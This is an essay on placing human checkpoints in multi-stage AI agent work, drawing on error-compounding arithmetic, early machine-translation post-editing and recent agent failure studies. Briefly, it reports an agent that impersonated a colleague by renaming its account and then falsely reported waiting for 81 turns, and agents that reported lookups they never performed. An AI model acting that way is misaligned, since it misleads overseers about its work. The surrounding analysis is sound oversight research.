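# Where to place human review in work shared between people and AI systems

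## The problem of placing human checks in a multi-stage task

People who hand part of a long task to an AI system usually keep some way of checking its work. They may approve a plan before the system starts, watch it work, read the result afterwards, or combine these. The placement of checks matters because human attention is scarce, and a badly placed check can use up much of it while missing serious errors. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel raised the question of placement for translation machines in the early 1950s, but it matters more now that AI systems take on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps.

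Suppose a research office asks an AI system for a public report on housing costs. The system interprets the request, searches for sources, chooses among them, extracts the figures, plans the argument, drafts the text, draws the charts, adds the references, edits the whole and publishes it on the office's website. While extracting the figures, it mistakes an annual rent for a monthly one. The plan then relies on the wrong figure, the draft repeats it, and the chart makes it look authoritative. A person who compared the extracted figures with the sources could have corrected the mistake in a minute. A person who reads the finished report sees a smooth argument with a reference, and has to open the source to notice the error. Yet an office that stops the system for a check after each step may spend as long checking the report as it would have spent writing it.

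### Stages, checkpoints and what a review costs

A *stage* is a distinct part of a task whose result the next part uses. Extracting the figures is a stage because the plan depends on them. A stage is larger than a single action by the machine and may contain dozens of searches and file edits.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an *agent*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system that can act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, add that an agent plans and acts autonomously towards a user's goal, which excludes a program that only completes lines of code as a person types. Here, an agent means an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the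 results. Its *trajectory* is the full record of its steps, actions and observations in one run. For the housing report, the trajectory includes every query, opened page and abandoned draft, and the published text is a small part of it.

A *checkpoint* is a point at which work is held or shown so that a person can inspect, correct or stop it. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Programmers also use the word for a saved state from which an interrupted program can restart. The two often occur together, as in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), where the program saves its state, waits for a person and continues from the saved state after the person answers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses the word in the first sense when it advises organisations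 to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

*Review effort* is the time and work a person spends on one checkpoint. The reviewer has to read the output, work out what the machine did and why, make a decision, and often read again after a correction. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed emphasized this rereading, because an agent that fixes one fault may change the code in several other places, and a careful reviewer then has to go through all of it again. The effort also depends on where the checkpoint is placed. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that users of a personal agent called OpenClaw found that checks before or after a run took little effort. They complained about checks during the run, such as a request to approve a step they had already approved, or a prompt that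 appeared where they could not answer it.

Reviews also affect one another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Ten checkpoints may therefore take ten times as much time as one but provide less than ten times the scrutiny.

### Before, during and after the machine's work

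Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted their developers' oversight practices into four kinds. Two take place before the agent starts work: setting limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and drafting a plan with it. The third is watching the log of actions during the work, with the option to pause or stop the run. The fourth is reviewing the finished output. The developers discussed this review most, and they rarely watched an agent in real time. The interviewers had asked explicitly about before, during and after, so the scheme partly reflects their questions, and twelve of the participants worked at the researchers' own company. But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, divides oversight in much the same way, into specification, action and inspection.

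"Before" is ambiguous when it describes human review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists "pre-execution approval" among the common patterns of oversight, using the term for a pause before each potentially consequential action. Such a pause comes before the action but in the middle of the run. If the housing agent asks permission to publish, it has already done nearly everything else. "Before", "during" and "after" are clearer as positions relative to the machine's work as a whole, so that a pause for a single action counts as review during the work.

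Each position lets a person see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent will enter ten steps later. Someone who reads the finished housing report can correct its sentences without learning that the agent discarded the best source at the third stage. Designers of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard therefore combine several controls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan, a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible or ambiguous, and a way to interrupt the agent or take over from it.

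### Doing, checking and seeing particular cases

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several arrangements that have little in common. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls (a tool call is one use of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 73% came from agents that appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This estimate does not distinguish between a person who wrote half of the work, one who approved every outgoing message and one who looked at one case in a hundred.

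Deciding which stages a person does is a matter of dividing the labour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes from Baum and Laux a distinction between a person whose contribution the process needs to produce anything and a person outside the process who can correct or override it. If the office's economist writes the plan for the housing report, she is the first kind, and her plan may need checking as much as the machine's draft does.

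An *oversight schedule* lists the stages of a task at which a person reviews the work, and it can stay the same for every run. *VALG* (2026) describes an example in an agent system for research in machine-learning theory. Human experts review the early stages, where the system looks for gaps in the literature and formulates theorems, because those decisions depend on what is worth researching. Once the theorem is fixed, separate AI reviewers check the proof against explicit criteria.

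In *deferral*, a rule or a learned policy passes individual cases from the machine to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* mentions typical triggers, including sensitive data and a confidence score below some threshold. If the office produces 500 local reports, a schedule might have a person check the extraction of figures in all 500, whereas a deferral rule might send her only the 40 in which two sources disagree. The deferral rule spares her the easy cases, but it is only as good as its ability to pick out the hard ones, and a wrong figure that both sources share will never reach her.

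An office can settle these questions separately. It might have the economist write every plan, an editor check the figures in every report, and a lawyer read only those reports that name a company. Evidence for one of these decisions does not automatically apply to the others. An office that knows a machine drafts better than a person, for instance, still does not know whether anyone should check the draft.

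### How small error rates add up

The usual argument for checking early starts from a piece of arithmetic. Let a task have *N* stages, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*. Assume that the stages fail independently and that the result is right only if every stage is right. Then, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out formally,

P(correct result) = (1 − *ε*)^*N*.

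If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. About four housing reports in ten would contain an error, even though each stage looks dependable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so with twenty such stages, all would be right about 36% of the time. Improving each stage delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the chance of a faultless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

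If a reviewer who catches and repairs 80% of errors checks every stage, the probability that a stage leaves an uncorrected error is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If she checks only the finished result, she repairs 80% of the 40% of runs that failed.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Probability of a correct result | Reviews per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0.95^10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Review of every stage | 0.99^10 | 0.90 | 10 |
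| One review of the finished result | 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |

The single final review comes out slightly ahead because of the runs with more than one error. A stage-by-stage reviewer has to catch each error separately, so she fully corrects a run with two errors only 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80). The calculation for the final review assumes an 80% chance of repairing the whole result, however many errors it contains. If the final reviewer also had to find each error separately, the final review would also yield 0.99^10, and the two arrangements would tie at 0.90. Under either assumption, the ten stage reviews are no more reliable than the single final one. The final review takes more than a tenth of the time needed for all ten, since reviewing a whole report takes longer than reviewing one stage.

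Wang and colleagues stress that the compounding formula is only a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and one stage's success is seldom independent of another's. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to twenty software subtasks. The models completed 74% of the twenty-subtask chains that at least one model passed, which is 33 percentage points more than the product of the success rates on the separate subtasks. Part of that gap probably arose because most subtasks did not depend on earlier ones, so a run could succeed without getting every subtask right. An error can also make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain some of that difference. To the extent that one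 error does lead to others, a reviewer who corrects it immediately also prevents the later ones, a benefit that the table leaves out.

### What the final review takes for granted

The figure of 0.92 rests on three assumptions, and the case for earlier checkpoints depends on how far they fail.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer at the end spots a mistake as readily as she would have at the stage where it arose. The rent figure shows why she might not. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered within the first fifth of the run, long before a final review would take place. Final review loses its advantage over review at every stage once the final reviewer's success rate falls from 80% to about 76%. At 50%, final review yields a correct result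 only 80% of the time, against 90% for review at every stage. Whether ten percentage points justify nine more reviews depends on the consequences of a wrong report for the office.

In the same calculation, a repair takes the same amount of work at any time. But a wrong figure that a reviewer finds at the fourth stage needs one correction, while the same figure found at the end may require a new plan, a new draft and new charts. If a single error is equally likely to arise at any of the ten stages, and the agent must redo that stage and everything after it, a repair at the end means redoing 5.5 stages on average. The redone stages can go wrong too. At 95% each, they would all come out right only about 76% of the time, so the phrase "fully repairs" leaves out either a further review or a remaining risk of error. Some of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues preferred to settle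 a design with the agent at the outset rather than change code later. One found that an agent that had gone wrong did not respond to correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nothing irreversible has happened by the time the reviewer looks. In the housing example the tenth stage is publication, so a review of the finished result has to come before that stage to prevent anything. When an agent asks only after an irreversible act, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". Such acts seem to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the actions in its sample as apparently irreversible, though nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can undo much of the work. A few well-placed checkpoints might therefore cover most of the danger. One OpenClaw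 user had reduced their own part to a single rule, "nothing sends without a human".

Human checks are hard to place because the irreversible action in a task may not come last. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer at the end of the run could have restored the name, but the message had already been sent.

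## How early machine translation divided the work

In 1933 Petr Troyanskii, a Soviet teacher of social science and the history of technology, patented a translating machine that left most of the translating to people. *The first MT patents* (Hutchins, 1993) prints the patent in English. The machine was a sloping desk under a broad movable belt, which carried a dictionary in six languages in parallel columns. An operator slid the belt until the right word lay under a camera, photographed it, and typed a sign for its grammatical role on a paper tape. A typist copied the film and tape into a text, a reviser gave each word its proper ending, and a literary editor polished the style. The operator needed to know only the language of the original, the reviser only the language of the translation, and the literary editor both.

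Troyanskii drew the division more sharply in a 1947 essay, which *Two precursors of machine translation* (Hutchins, 2004) summarises. One of his examples was the French sentence *Le parti périt s'il commence à cacher ses erreurs* ("The party perishes if it begins to hide its errors"). First, a French speaker reduces each word to its base form and adds a sign for its grammar, so that *périt* becomes *périr-as*, where *-as* marks the present tense. The machine then replaces each French base form with a Russian one and keeps the signs unchanged, which gives *pogibat'-as*. Finally, a Russian speaker who knows no French turns this into the correct form, *pogibaet*. Only the machine translates between the two languages. People prepare the text for it because, Troyanskii argued, any machine needs its material in a form it can process.

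By then he had also dropped the requirement that the literary editor know both languages. Bilingual people were scarce, and he promoted the machine as a way to translate without them. He claimed, without proof, that the cost of translation could fall to one per cent of what it had been. A meeting of linguists and engineers at the Soviet Academy of Sciences rejected the machine in 1944. According to *The precursors and the pioneers*, a chapter of Hutchins's history of the field, his idea had no direct influence on later work. The Americans who took up machine translation after the war independently arrived at much the same division of work.

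### Bar-Hillel's question

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel held the first full-time post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his job was to review the field's prospects. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he concluded that fully automatic translation would be inaccurate because no machine could yet choose between the meanings of a word. A person had to take part where accuracy mattered, so he asked, "Which parts of the process should be given to the human partner?"

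He offered three considerations. The more the person does, the simpler the machine can be. The person should work at the beginning or the end, or both, but preferably not in the middle. And the person should need only one of the two languages. He thought this last point was perhaps the most important, because expert translators were the bottleneck. He would still accept a bilingual partner if the work took only a small part of the usual time. A chemist who knew Russian, helped by colleagues who did not, might get through fifty papers in the time it would otherwise take to do one.

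He gave only half a sentence of explanation for keeping people out of the middle of the process, an appeal to "a well-known principle of electronic computer handling". His remarks on cost suggest that the rule came from the price of computers. A translating machine would pay for itself only if it ran full-time, and it would stand idle whenever it stopped in mid-sentence to wait for an editor. He did not claim that people judge a translation better before or after the machine runs than partway through.

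Bar-Hillel used the term *pre-editor* for the person who works on the original before the machine does, and *post-editor* for the person who works on the machine's output. The pre-editor, who knows the original language, removes grammatical ambiguities and puts the words into the order that the target language requires. The post-editor, who knows the target language, chooses between meanings and smooths the style. A *bilingual editor* handles problems the other two can't solve. All three do part of the translating, so the process needs their contributions to produce anything. Nobody in the scheme has the sole job of checking a finished translation.

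### Millions of sentences and a few easy choices

The post-editor's task looked impossible at first. Suppose that a German sentence has 25 words and that the dictionary offers two English renderings for each. The number of candidate sentences is then

2^25 = 33,554,432,

and for a sentence of 60 words it is about 10^18. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, despaired of any editor finding the right sentence among so many, and turned to the pre-editor instead.

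Bar-Hillel replied that the post-editor never has to choose between whole sentences. He relied on a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Abraham Kaplan found that two words on either side of an ambiguous word reduce its ambiguity, on average, almost as much as possible. Bar-Hillel suspected that most of this reduction usually comes from a single informative neighbour. If so, the editor makes 25 small choices, each by looking at a nearby word, and the effort grows with the length of the sentence rather than with the number of possible combinations.

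In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) printed columns of English words that a dictionary machine might produce for a German sentence about microscopes, and invited readers to work out the translation. The column for *verschiedenen* listed "different", "differing", "unlike", "various" and "deceased", and the next listed "property", "quality" and several similar nouns. No one who sees "property" will pick "deceased". Bar-Hillel expected most readers to come close to the right translation, although the columns allowed some 50,000 combinations even without counting the prepositions.

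The demonstration was weaker than it looked, because he had composed the columns himself for a machine that did not exist. The sample in his 1951 paper also assumed that the machine had already worked out the grammar and word order, which he counted among the unsolved problems. By 1953 he was less sure that the editor could manage the load, and conceded that it might be too great for any practical purpose in sentences of sixty or seventy words.

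A more serious difficulty is that a combination can make sense without being what the author wrote. *Looking back to 1952*, Hutchins's review of the first conference on machine translation, quotes Bar-Hillel's own warning that some literal translations "will make sense but the wrong sense", and that the post-editor will be unable to find this out. His example was *es gibt eine Puppe*, which means "there is a doll", though *es gibt* is literally "it gives". A dictionary that simply lists "is" as another rendering of *gibt* also allows "she is a doll", and an editor who reads only English has no reason to object. Hutchins adds that post-editors have since found the danger smaller than Bar-Hillel imagined. But he also thinks it was a mistake to suppose that a post-editor needs no knowledge of the original, because good work requires someone who can check what the author meant.

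### The cock, the hammer and the faucet

Reifler's pre-editor has the original text and knows its language. The German word *Hahn* can mean a cock, the hammer of a gun or a faucet. Reifler proposed a dictionary that would show the pre-editor these three senses in German, as *Tier* (animal), *Gewehr* (gun) and *Wasser* (water), each with a number. If the text was about rifles, the pre-editor would tag the word with a 2, and the machine would print "hammer". The pre-editor would need no English, and could quickly tell from the whole passage which sense was meant, while an English reader of the machine's output could only infer it.

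He also considered how to limit the pre-editor's work. In a design that Hutchins quotes, the pre-editor dials the text into the machine, which looks up every word as it arrives. A word with only one possible translation goes straight through. When a word has several, the machine shows the dictionary entry on a screen, and the pre-editor picks the sense. The machine thus selects the words that need a person's attention, using a simple rule based on the number of translations in the dictionary.

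Reifler's other schemes would have required more effort from the public. In one, writers of every language would capitalize the first letter of nouns, the second letter of main verbs and the third letter of adjectives before a noun, so Germans would write *er hEgt die frOmme Hoffnung* ("he cherishes the pious hope"). Hutchins suspects that such eccentric proposals put researchers off pre-editing for years.

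Bar-Hillel had a better reason for doubt, which was that nobody can foresee every problem a text will cause in a language they do not know. A German may see nothing ambiguous in a word that has two English translations. Reifler's dictionary solves this problem for single words, because someone has already compared the two languages and listed the distinctions that matter, but it does not help with word order or idiom. In *The Machine and the Man*, a survey of the jobs that translating machines would create, Yngve (1954) reported that the idea of the pre-editor was "nearly dead", since most researchers now expected to mechanise all of the pre-editor's tasks. He added that post-editors do better if they also know the original language and the subject, which removes much of the saving that had made the post-editor attractive.

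### The last ten per cent of the words

Computer memory was expensive, so some of Bar-Hillel's contemporaries hoped to use a small dictionary. He agreed that 10,000 well-chosen entries would cover more than 90% of the words in an average German text. But he did not accept the widely held view that an intelligent editor could fill in the rest.

The words are missing because they are rare, and rare words are the hardest to guess. In information theory, a word that a reader expects with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. A word with an even chance of coming next carries one bit, and a word with one chance in a thousand carries about ten. In the sentence about microscopes, an editor could easily restore a lost "of" or "the", but if "electron microscope" were missing, the editor could not tell from the rest of the sentence which instrument was named alongside the optical one. Bar-Hillel thought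 that filling such gaps would be slow at best, and sometimes impossible in the most decisive places.

The share of words a machine can handle is therefore a poor guide to the share of work it saves. A machine that handles nine words in ten may still leave most of the difficulty to a person, who must know both languages. Bar-Hillel saw two solutions. Engineers could build a memory large enough for all of German, which he estimated at one to two million words, or an office could employ a pre-editor, a post-editor and, only for the remainder, a bilingual expert. He called the second solution the cheapest and theoretically simplest, and believed it could work with existing machinery.

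Bar-Hillel then argued for pursuing partnerships of this kind at the immediate expense of research on fully automatic translation. In 1959 the British researcher Karen Spärck Jones objected, in *Note on the Inappropriateness of the Division Made by Bar-Hillel*, that partnerships also have considerable theoretical difficulties. The machine still has to handle words with several meanings, and she thought that limiting each word to one or a few of them was a poor solution. She also doubted that a machine could take over the human operations one at a time without changes to what it already did. She thought each addition would more likely force its designers to reorganise the existing procedures. The note is a page long and offers no worked case. But if she was right, Bar-Hillel's first consideration needs a qualification, because a machine kept simple by the work people do around it may need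 rebuilding once they stop doing that work.

### What post-editing cost

By the early 1960s there were working machine translation systems, which the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) examined for the American government. Its 1966 report, published by the National Academies, is best known for its unfavorable assessment of machine translation. In the chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, the committee recalled that researchers at Georgetown University had tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work. They had to use post-editing, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

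The chapter also prints sample translations from several systems, which show how the post-editor's job was changing. One program still gave alternatives, such as "tissues/cloth", and left the choice to the reader. The program of the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division usually gave only one word, and it printed "cages of different fabrics" where other programs had "cells" of different tissues. Listing alternatives makes the text harder to read, but it shows the editor where the translation is uncertain, which a single rendering for every word does not.

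The cost figures appear in *Machine-Aided Translation at Mannheim and Luxembourg*, another chapter of the National Academies' report.

| Arrangement | Cost per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- |
| Air Force, translators on the staff | $40 |
| Air Force, machine with post-editors | $36 |
| Translators on contract | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 |

The last figure is for English words and the others are for Russian words, so the gap is not exact, but it is still large. Experts also compared the Joint Publications Research Service's text with the Air Force's post-edited output and judged the Service's text better. Post-editing was cheaper than using the Air Force's own translators and, according to the Air Force's figures, faster. A large part of the cost came from assembling the final document with its figures and equations, which a better machine would not have changed.

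*Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, an appendix to the National Academies' report, describes an experiment that the committee ran itself. The committee sent 23 translators two passages from a Russian book on cybernetics, one to translate and the other to post-edit from a machine's version. The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks, but the four fastest translators dropped from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, and the four slowest rose from 5.3 to 8.5. Chance alone would produce some of this change, since people picked out for an unusually fast or slow time on one passage tend to be nearer the average on the next. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the fast translators also reported more often that post-editing was the harder task. The ten translators with experience of post-editing averaged 8.6 words a minute and the others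 8.8, so practice made no visible difference.

Only one of the 23 post-editors seldom had to consult the Russian. Eight found that they almost had to translate the passage themselves to edit it, and the other fourteen fell in between. All of them could read Russian, so the experiment did not test how an editor who could not read it would do, but the results suggest that such an editor would struggle. The committee concluded that post-editors could not yet work without a copy of the original.

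Post-editing also did not bring machine output fully up to the level of human translation. In an earlier study that the committee cites, comprehension in physics was 29% lower among readers of unedited machine output than among readers of human translations, and post-editing reduced the deficit to 13%. In the earth sciences, post-editing reduced the comprehension deficit only from 25% to 23%, but accuracy improved more, from 16% below the human version to 5% below.

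The most encouraging numbers in the report came from an arrangement in which people did all the translating and the machine only supplied a glossary. At the German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in a particular text, in the order they occurred. In a trial with four translators and four texts, those who worked with ordinary dictionaries needed on average 66% more time than those who had the glossary, and those with the glossary made a third fewer errors. The trial was small, but the result fits Bar-Hillel's point about rare words, because the machine supplied the terms that a translator would otherwise have had to look up.

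### Kay on the proofreader's burden

Martin Kay, a linguist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked in *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980) why programs that were often right saved so little labour. He gave the example of the French pronoun *il*, which may be "he" or "it" in English, depending on what it refers to. A program might get 90% of pronouns right for a customer who needs a reliable translation. If it could mark the doubtful 10%, a proofreader would check only those. Because it cannot, the proofreader has to check every pronoun, and finding and checking each one is "expensive relative to making the correction". Kay concluded that the remaining work is therefore essentially the same whether the program is right 99% of the time or 50%.

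A sentence contains many decisions as difficult as this one, and errors compound across them as they do across the stages of any long task. If a program gets each of seven decisions right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets all seven right is 0.9^7, or about 48%. It therefore makes at least one mistake in just over half of such passages, and nothing in the text shows where. Kay concluded that a system that falls short of the acceptable standard by any amount might as well fail grossly, because the burden on the proofreader will be very large in either case.

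His other complaint was that errors lead to further errors. The decisions in a translation are rarely independent, since one often determines which come next. After an early mistake, the program faces choices that make no sense, and whatever it chooses will be wrong. In one of Kay's sentences, *Ils signeront le document pourvu que leur gouvernement accepte*, *pourvu que* means "provided that", but *pourvu* can also be a participle meaning "supplied". A program that takes it for a participle must then choose between "supplied" and "furnished", and both are wrong.

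A post-editor has more to correct when early errors cause later ones. If a program makes seven independent decisions and each is right 90% of the time, the post-editor will find 0.7 errors on average. If instead each decision is right 90% of the time when all the earlier ones were right, and always wrong otherwise, the average rises to 2.3. Someone who corrected each error as it occurred, before the program built on it, would still make only 0.7 corrections on average. Real sentences fall somewhere between the two assumptions.

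### Asking the translator in the middle

Kay's remedy was to let the translator intervene during translation. He described an imaginary system, the "translator's amanuensis" (an amanuensis is a secretary who takes dictation), which would begin as little more than a word processor with a good dictionary. Later it would add a command to translate a selected piece of text. The translator could let the program run and edit the result, as post-editors had always done, or ask to be consulted about certain kinds of decision, such as what a pronoun refers to. Normally, the program would consult the translator at the first decision in a chain and use the answer to guide the rest.

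Kay wanted the program to pursue every reading of a sentence before asking anything, so that it would ask fewer questions. In the example above, both readings of *pourvu* can be translated as "provided that", though barely, so the program can print that without asking the translator. If the readings have no translation in common, the program can work out which decisions separate them and ask the fewest and easiest questions. Reifler's machine would have asked about every word with more than one dictionary sense, even when the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear.

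An early answer from the translator can also settle later cases. A post-editor who changes a technical term on the first page must expect to change it again throughout the document. In Kay's system, the translator would decide once, and the program would apply that decision to every later occurrence. Kay was wary of a program that learned in this way from its own choices, since it would repeat a bad early decision throughout the text, so the amanuensis would store only what the translator had agreed to.

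Kay's design goes against Bar-Hillel's rule that the person should stay out of the middle of the process. The rule made sense in 1951, when pausing for a question left an expensive machine idle, but by 1980 that reason had largely disappeared. Kay mocks an American government office where a computer translated foreign texts into English at night and people then corrected the results with coloured pencils and typed them out again. In his own design, the translator sits at a screen with a keyboard and a device for pointing at words. The computer can be a small one under the desk or a large time-sharing machine that serves other users while one of them thinks. Reifler had imagined something similar in 1952 with his dictionary screen. Hutchins thinks it anticipated interactive systems such as MIND, which Kay described in 1973.

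However, Kay gave up the possibility of replacing scarce translators with people who know only one language, which Bar-Hillel had valued. The amanuensis makes translators more productive, but a translator who knows both languages must be present throughout.

The scheme also depends on the program detecting when it is uncertain, because it will not ask about an ambiguity it fails to detect. Kay had argued that a program which is usually right is of little use unless something shows when it is wrong, and the same applies here. The translator can avoid missed ambiguities by asking to see every decision of a certain kind, such as every pronoun, but must then check all of them, as the proofreader did. Modern quality estimation software is meant to show where a translation may be wrong by predicting how good each piece is. Kay had no such tool and no results, and he says that the amanuensis did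 not exist and probably never would.

### When checking costs more than correcting

Kay's claim that accuracy hardly matters depends on the price of checking relative to the price of correcting, and a formula makes this easy to test. Let a text contain *n* decisions, of which the program gets a proportion *p* right. Let *c* be the time it takes to check one decision and *r* the time to correct one. Without any flags, the proofreader spends

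*n*[*c* + (1 − *p*)*r*].

If the program could flag exactly the wrong decisions, proofreading would take only *n*(1 − *p*)(*c* + *r*). The table shows the minutes needed for 100 decisions, using invented but plausible times.

| Decisions the program gets right | No flags: 20 seconds to check, 2 to correct | No flags: 2 seconds to check, 20 to correct | Perfect flags, either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
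| 50% | 35.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 33.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 33.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

Kay is right when checking takes most of the proofreader's time. Raising a program's accuracy from 50% to 99% then saves less than two minutes out of 35, while perfect flags on the output of a program that is right 90% of the time would save thirty minutes. When correcting takes most of the time, the same improvement in accuracy removes four fifths of the work, and flags add much less.

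Pronouns suit Kay's argument unusually well, because the proofreader has to work out what each one refers to but can correct it by changing a few letters. A garbled sentence, by contrast, is easy to spot but slow to rewrite. The translators in ALPAC's experiment complained mostly of the second kind of trouble: contorted syntax, too many alternatives, and the time that purely mechanical revisions took. Their experience does not show that checking took more effort than correcting in 1966. Kay's premise became more plausible as editing on a screen made corrections easier, so the word processor he recommended strengthened his case against the translation programs of his day.

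The formula also leaves out the time the work would take without a machine. Choosing a pronoun by hand takes hardly longer than checking one, so a program that doesn't flag which choices to check saves almost nothing. Other tasks take far longer to do than to check. If a chart for the report on housing costs takes an hour to draw and five minutes to compare with the figures, a program that draws it correctly nine times in ten is well worth having, even without flags.

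Kay also assumes that the reader needs every decision to be right. Yngve had described a scientist who looks through a hundred rough translations to find the one paper worth translating properly. That scientist doesn't correct the translations, and the difference between 50% and 90% accuracy may determine whether they are usable for this purpose.

Kay's two arguments are also less compatible than he suggests. The first depends on corrections being quick, but if early errors cascade, correcting them at the end takes much more work, and a more accurate program does then spare the post-editor a good deal of it. In the housing report, comparing the wrong rent figure with the source takes a minute at any stage, but correcting it takes longer the later it is found.

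## Where errors enter, spread and become visible

Late corrections take more work when errors enter early and stay hidden while the machine builds on them. Kay argued that errors behave this way in translation programs, and since 2025 several research groups have looked for the same pattern in AI agents. Most went through the records of failed runs step by step, and one restarted agents partway through a run to see whether they could still succeed.

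### Four points in a failing run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git records. At step 2, the agent's command to move into the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and over the next sixteen steps it wrote every page of the site there. The error did not become visible until step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished work and git reported that the folder was not a repository.

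The *origin* of a failure is the earliest step at which a run goes wrong in a way that leads to the failure. The *decisive error* is the one that determines the failure, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it. In this run, both are at step 2. The *point of no return*, after which the run does not recover, is step 6. The *symptom*, the step at which the failure becomes visible, is step 23. The agent had four steps to notice its mistake before the point of no return, then worked for another 17 before the failure became visible.

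The origin and the decisive error can differ when a wrong belief comes before the action that relies on it. The agent in the housing example might note in its plan that all its sources give monthly rents, then two stages later enter an annual rent as a monthly one. The plan is the origin, but many readers would mark the extraction as the decisive error because the wrong figure first appears there. Wang and colleagues compared their origins with the decisive steps that human experts had marked in 88 failed runs. They matched in 40 runs. In 37 the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In the other 11 it came later, mostly because the experts had marked an error that the agents later repaired.

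The experts' marks come from Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published with a formal definition. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones so that they are correct too, and call the result *τ*^(*t*). The error at *t* is decisive if

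*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*^(*t*)) = 0,

and if several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this definition is too generous. If every later action is correct, then correcting almost any mistake yields a success, even a mistake that did no harm, so the definition picks out the first mistake of any kind. The experts relied on their own judgement of which mistakes were serious. Each of them was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

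*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point from which every possible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the second agent, because its job was to verify facts and the run could still have been saved until then. An office that applied this rule to the housing report would attribute a wrong rent to the editor who missed it rather than to the agent that misread it.

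Zhao and colleagues mark the point of no return where they see no successful recovery afterwards, but they note that recovery may still have been possible. For example, someone who looked at the website at step 22 could have moved the finished pages into the right folder. The point of no return marks when the agent, left to itself, stopped having a chance, but a person may still be able to save the run after that.

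### How early the errors come

The 88 runs that Wang and colleagues took from Who&When come from two systems in which teams of agents answered questions using web searches, files and code. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed set of specialists, while CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a new team for each question. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. The distance figure adds little because Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run, so an early origin almost guarantees a long distance.

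Seven failed runs from a second collection bring the total to 95. In 34 of these, the fault entered while an agent was carrying out an action, in 24 while it was deciding what to do, and in 13 during task setup. The other 24 entered while agents were interpreting results, verifying, recovering or delivering. In ten of the 13 setup faults, a CaptainAgent manager gave its team a garbled version of the question or a different one, so the agents never saw the real question. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults began as wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% began as fabrications, such as a lookup that the agent reported but never performed, and 11% as misread or dropped observations.

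Zhao and colleagues studied agents that work through a computer's command line. They tested seven models on 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, using three scaffolds (programs that give a model its context and carry out its commands). Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. An AI model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole run and settled every label. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16.

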